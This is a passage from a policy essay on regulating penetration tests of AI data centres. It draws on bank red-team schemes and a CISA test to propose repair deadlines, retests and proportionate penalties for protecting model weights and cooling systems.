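The European Commission warns that the tests can also crash or damage systems and lose or expose data. The hypothetical $20 billion cluster loses about $11 million of its value a day, so even a brief accidental shutdown would be expensive. The operator could use a small copy of the cluster for the riskiest steps, but the copy wouldn't have the real site's forgotten accounts or its staff's bad habits. Both banking schemes therefore test live systems, with a few managers who can stop the test. The British guide also lets testers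 stop once they reach a point from which a real attacker could do damage. This seems the right rule for tests of power and cooling.

Frequent testing may lead defenders to dismiss a real intruder as another exercise, because they know that testers are often in the network. The managers who know about a test must be able to check quickly which activity belongs to the testers, and the defenders should treat every alarm as real until they are told it is a test.

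### After a failed test

When a test exposes a flaw, the operator should first fix it and search for anyone who has already exploited it. During its 2023 test, CISA promptly told the agency being tested about the unpatched server its testers had used to get in. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw. At an AI facility, an intruder might have stolen the model weights before the test began.

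British banks write a repair plan, and the regulator follows their progress for six to 12 months or longer. That would be too slow if a test found a direct route to the weights. An AI operator could have 72 hours to close such a route or move the weights somewhere safer, and 90 days to fix lesser faults. The regulator should repeat the failed test within six months, with some changes so that the defenders can't just prepare for the same attack.

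Fining a company for every failure would give it a reason to seek easy tests and argue with the referees, as nuclear licensees did over graded exercises. But a test with no consequences is easy to ignore. The regulator should therefore punish mishandling a test more severely than failing it. It should penalize an operator that tips off its guards, hides a weak system or misses a repair deadline, but not one that fails, reports the fault and fixes it promptly.

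The EU rules strongly encourage regulators not to let the people managing a bank's test supervise that bank while the test is under way. An AI regulator could do the same, so that operators could speak more openly with the test managers. It should still publish whether each site passed or failed, after the operator has fixed the faults found. The Bank of England's anonymous summaries would work less well for AI because there are so few leading developers that readers could probably guess which company had which fault.

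How much of a site's work is suspended should depend on the danger that the test reveals. Under the government-enforced regime that Mitch and colleagues describe, the regulator could suspend a company's operations, but it wouldn't always need to shut down the whole cluster. If testers had removed the dummy file and the route was still open after 72 hours, the operator could lose permission to hold its most capable models at that site while continuing to run less sensitive ones. If they had gained control of the cooling, moving the weights wouldn't prevent sabotage, so the operator might have to disconnect the cooling controls and run the cooling by hand. A second failure through the same route should normally bring a suspension until the site passes a new test, because the operator's repairs haven't worked.
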